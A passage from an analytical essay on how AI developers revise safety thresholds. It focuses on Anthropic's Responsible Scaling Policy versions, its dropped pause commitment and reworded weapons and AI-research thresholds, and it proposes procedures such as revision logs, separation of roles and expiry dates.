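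NASA's standards slipped in this way before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any erosion of them. When hot gas eroded some of the rings and the shuttles still came back, NASA kept flying. On one flight the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the unexpected erosion was evidence of a fault and did not show a safety margin.

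### Fixed, free and rule-bound targets

A developer can promise never to weaken its target, or it can keep the right to revise the target whenever it likes. It can also allow revision only under rules it sets beforehand, covering who may propose a change, who decides and what evidence they need.

The choice depends mostly on two probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the original limit is badly wrong, and *t* the chance that the developer would drop a sound limit under commercial pressure. If both mistakes do one unit of harm, a fixed commitment has an expected harm of *q*. Free revision has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*t*, assuming the developer corrects every bad limit. Now suppose *q* is 0.3, and a rule-bound procedure approves 80% of justified changes and blocks 75% of unjustified ones.

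| Arrangement | Expected cost if the developer resists pressure fairly well (*t* = 0.2) | Expected cost if it gives in easily (*t* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed commitment | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Free revision | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Revision under rules | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The rules do best here only because the example assumes they work. If they blocked just 10% of unjustified changes, the figure in the last column would be 0.44, which is worse than having no rules, because the developer would do the paperwork and still drop sound limits.

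### The pause that Anthropic promised

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before those models reached the next capability level. The second version contained an exception, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

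Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains no general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises two of the four thresholds.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
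| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, extend them to the likeliest routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make a strong argument that threat actors would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Automated AI research | Complete ambitious security projects, keep and search records of critical development work, assess alignment systematically, and publish risk reports | Make that argument for state-backed groups and for the company's own staff, up to the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |

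Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, Anthropic has crossed the AI research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic must match them. Meeting the threshold, as Anthropic declared it had in November 2026, therefore doesn't by itself oblige the company to delay.

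### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. This evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

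Some of the later safeguards were also beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

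Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked full-time on the policy since joining the company in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the old commitments were harming safety work. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed the higher thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also worries that the security standard led staff to focus on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and neglect more ordinary security. The next standard was so far out of reach that staff could only try ideas that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements. He compares the situation to running, where someone will go faster trying for a personal best than for a world record.

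His account of the pressure is credible because it reflects badly on his employer, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pause. The pressure arose because Anthropic itself decided whether its model had crossed the threshold that would require it to pause. It could have reduced that pressure by giving the decision to an outside evaluator. His point about unachievable goals is harder to answer, since no evaluator could have made the later safeguards possible.

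Karnofsky also denies that a unilateral pause would have alerted the world to the danger. Anthropic adopted stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high, and thinks that a company that paused during that time would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

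### The people who relied on the promise

Critics replied that others had relied on the pause commitment. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He had always expected major changes, because a completely new kind of policy was unlikely to be right the first time.

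Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, so nobody could reasonably have expected the wording to stay the same. But the exception in the second version applied only if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold first and Anthropic would add little to the risk. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. A careful reader of the second version would not have expected that, so the critics seem right that the change was more than an ordinary update.

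Anthropic may still have been right to drop the commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Changing the policy openly, before it forced a pause, was better than waiting until the day it would have applied. Still, the change makes Anthropic's next promise less believable, including any promise to respect shared limits like the ones OpenAI has proposed.

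A notice period would have reduced the harm. If the 2023 policy had required six months' public notice before Anthropic could withdraw the pause commitment, employees and rivals would have known what they could rely on. Version 3.0 still doesn't require advance notice, since Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

### Two reworded thresholds

Anthropic reworded two thresholds between February and its August 2026 risk report. The later wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

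| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 | Easier or harder to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel weapons: help from the model | It significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | It substitutes for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Harder |
| Novel weapons: possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
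| AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled or should soon, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further | Mixed, but mostly harder |

A model that saves a team of weapons experts a year of work gives them significant help, but it doesn't replace a specialist they lack. According to The Next Web, the August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. The models had not necessarily crossed the February threshold, which also required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. But the new threshold's tougher capability test seems to matter more for current models than its easier damage test. In thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts replacing scarce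 experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

Anthropic changed the AI research threshold in stages. In April, it clarified that the threshold meant twice as much progress in AI capabilities, not twice as much output from each researcher. Anthropic (2026) describes this on its policy updates page as no significant change of substance, but the clarification ruled out the reading that would have made the threshold easier to reach.

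The July revision covers the case where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress without AI used to run at 10 points a year and would now be 6 because companies are short of chips, but AI tools raise it to 15. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI but only 1.5 times the old pace, so it doesn't reach the threshold by the second route. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue steadily instead of accelerating, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a sensible way to define an acceleration, but AI could be doing much of the research in this example, so the company might still need the safeguards that the threshold requires.

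The July wording also makes the threshold easier to trigger. It can now be met separately by the replacement of researchers, and Anthropic can count acceleration that it only expects. Anthropic relied on expected acceleration when it declared the threshold met in November, so the new wording didn't make the threshold impossible to meet. The timing was still awkward, because the revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report, when the company was very close to the threshold. The revision probably didn't change the result, because overall progress was speeding up and the new exclusion applies to steady or slowing progress.

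### A procedure for revision

A developer should decide in advance what will trigger a review of its target. Planners do this under deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities, by choosing warning signs to monitor. The British government's Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, for example, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, and provides for a full review every ten years. If the sea rises faster than expected, officials can bring decisions forward. An AI developer could review its target on a fixed date, after a serious incident, or when its models reach a test's maximum score.

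A disappointing result for a model awaiting release should not be enough to change the rule for that model. Mowshowitz argues that companies should sometimes loosen their rules, but that they need a much stronger reason when a pending event prompts the change. A developer could apply this by letting a looser rule cover only models whose testing starts after the rule is published. Anthropic's record shows why this would help. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and brought that standard into force for a new model the same month. The company argued that the threats in question didn't require protection against such people. That may be true, but outsiders would find it easier to believe if Anthropic had made the change well before it needed the narrower standard.

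The people who decide whether a model meets a safety target should be different from the people who change the target. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It would be safer to let employees and outside evaluators propose changes too, and to require the Trust's consent before Anthropic loosens a threshold.

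The developer should publish the old wording beside the new and explain the change. Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online, marks many of the changes and maintains a changelog. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their safety frameworks. But a justification can leave out what readers most need to know. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the new weapons threshold as one that will "better track the threat model of concern", without stating whether it is easier or harder to trigger. METR set a better example when it updated its review of Anthropic's February report. It published both versions, listed the differences and recommended the original to readers.

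People deciding whether to change the target should ask whether they would make the same change if the results had gone the other way. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Students told only to be unbiased still favoured the study that supported their view. There was much less bias among students told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

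Anthropic reported in 2024 that, in the first year under its safety policy, it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. That would have been just as true if the team had finished three days early, but then nobody would have had to explain a missed deadline. A three-day delay also doesn't obviously call for three extra months. In version 3.0 of the policy, the company commits to trying not to lower its safety goals simply because it can't achieve them. To check a proposed change against that commitment, it could ask whether it would make the same change if the result had been the opposite.

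A developer also needs a measure outside the target to tell whether a revision worked. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has managed duck hunting this way since 1995. Its program is one of the best-known examples of adaptive management, which treats each decision as an experiment. The agency keeps several competing models of how hunting affects the number of mallards. Each spring, it compares their predictions with a count of the birds and gives more weight to the more accurate models. An AI developer that loosens a filter could likewise predict how many serious incidents will follow and compare the prediction with reports from users and outside researchers, but nobody's bonus should depend on keeping those reports down.

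Revisions should also have expiry dates. When a temporary loosening expires, the stricter rule should return automatically unless someone justifies an extension. An extra precaution should also lapse unless someone can show that it still has an effect. But the main limit should stay in force until the developer adopts a replacement, because otherwise a company could remove it by failing to review it.

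### A revision log

A log can help readers tell better measurement from a lower standard, even when either would let a model pass. The earlier limit of one extra grid attack per century, for example, assumed 20 attempts a year and let a model raise attackers' success on the first step from 20% to at most 45%. Suppose a new model raises it to 48% and so requires stronger safeguards. Three people then propose changes.

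| Proposed change | Kind of change | Success with the model | Threshold | Are stronger safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48% | 45% | Yes |
| Correct the grading of both test groups | Better measurement | 46% | 44% | Yes |
| Also use a new estimate of 10 attempts a year | New evidence about the danger | 46% | 69% | No |
| Instead accept two extra attacks per century | Lower standard | 46% | 69% | No |

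The graders had counted some failures as successes in both groups. Correcting these errors lowers the model's result by two points, but it also lowers the success rate without the model from 20% to 19%, so the threshold falls too. If the developer had regraded only the group that used the model, the model would have looked one point safer than it was.

The last two changes both raise the threshold from 45% to 69%, but for different reasons. With half as many attempts, the developer can allow twice the rise in success per attempt without accepting more attacks, whereas doubling the limit means accepting twice as many attacks. A reader who saw only the old and new thresholds couldn't tell which change had been made. If the developer adopted both, the threshold would be 119%, so no result could trigger safeguards.

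The log should also record who made each decision and whether the result prompted it. Independent graders can approve the first correction, especially if they check every test, not just the failures. A security agency should supply the estimate of attempts, ideally on a schedule independent of the developer's releases. Whoever set the tolerable number of attacks has to decide whether to double it. They might have a good reason, such as a large benefit from the model, but the log should still label the change "lower standard".

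### Targets that can only tighten

A safety target that can be tightened but never loosened can require ever more work, even though banning loosening may seem safer. Suppose a developer starts with a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and halves it every year. After ten years the limit is about 1 in a million, and the number of clean trials needed to support it has risen from 3,000 to about 3.1 million. Each year's target has a clear stopping point, and each increase can look reasonable compared with the year before. But the increases can continue indefinitely without anyone asking whether a failure rate of 1 in a million is worth the effort it takes to reach.

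Honest mistakes also build up under such a rule. Suppose ten yearly reviews each estimate the right limit, with independent errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and have a standard deviation equal to a factor of three. If the developer may only tighten the limit, it ends up with the strictest of the ten estimates, which will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too strict, or more than five times as strict as it should be. This happens even if no review is biased, because later reviews can correct a limit that is too loose but not one that is too strict. If the developer could only loosen the limit, it would end up too loose by the same factor.

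People also respond to such a rule before it takes effect. In 1980, the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar problem in planned economies, where planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, so managers had a reason to hold back output. A safety team that expects every good result to become next year's minimum has a reason to report a slightly worse one. Companies may also set weak rules to begin with. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would see later loosening as dishonourable.

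A rule that lets a target move in only one direction can still limit how far it moves if each change must pass a separate test. US law forbids the Department of Energy from weakening its efficiency standards for household appliances. The department must review each standard at least every six years, but it may tighten one only if the change is technologically feasible and economically justified. If making refrigerators more efficient would cost more than it is worth, the standard stays the same.

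This rule still gives the department no way to undo a standard that turns out to be too strict. That may be tolerable for refrigerators, which engineers understand well. AI developers are much more likely to set a limit in the wrong place, so they need to be able to move it in either direction. They can reasonably demand stronger evidence for loosening a limit than for tightening it, but they should write down what evidence would be enough, and it must be evidence they could realistically find.
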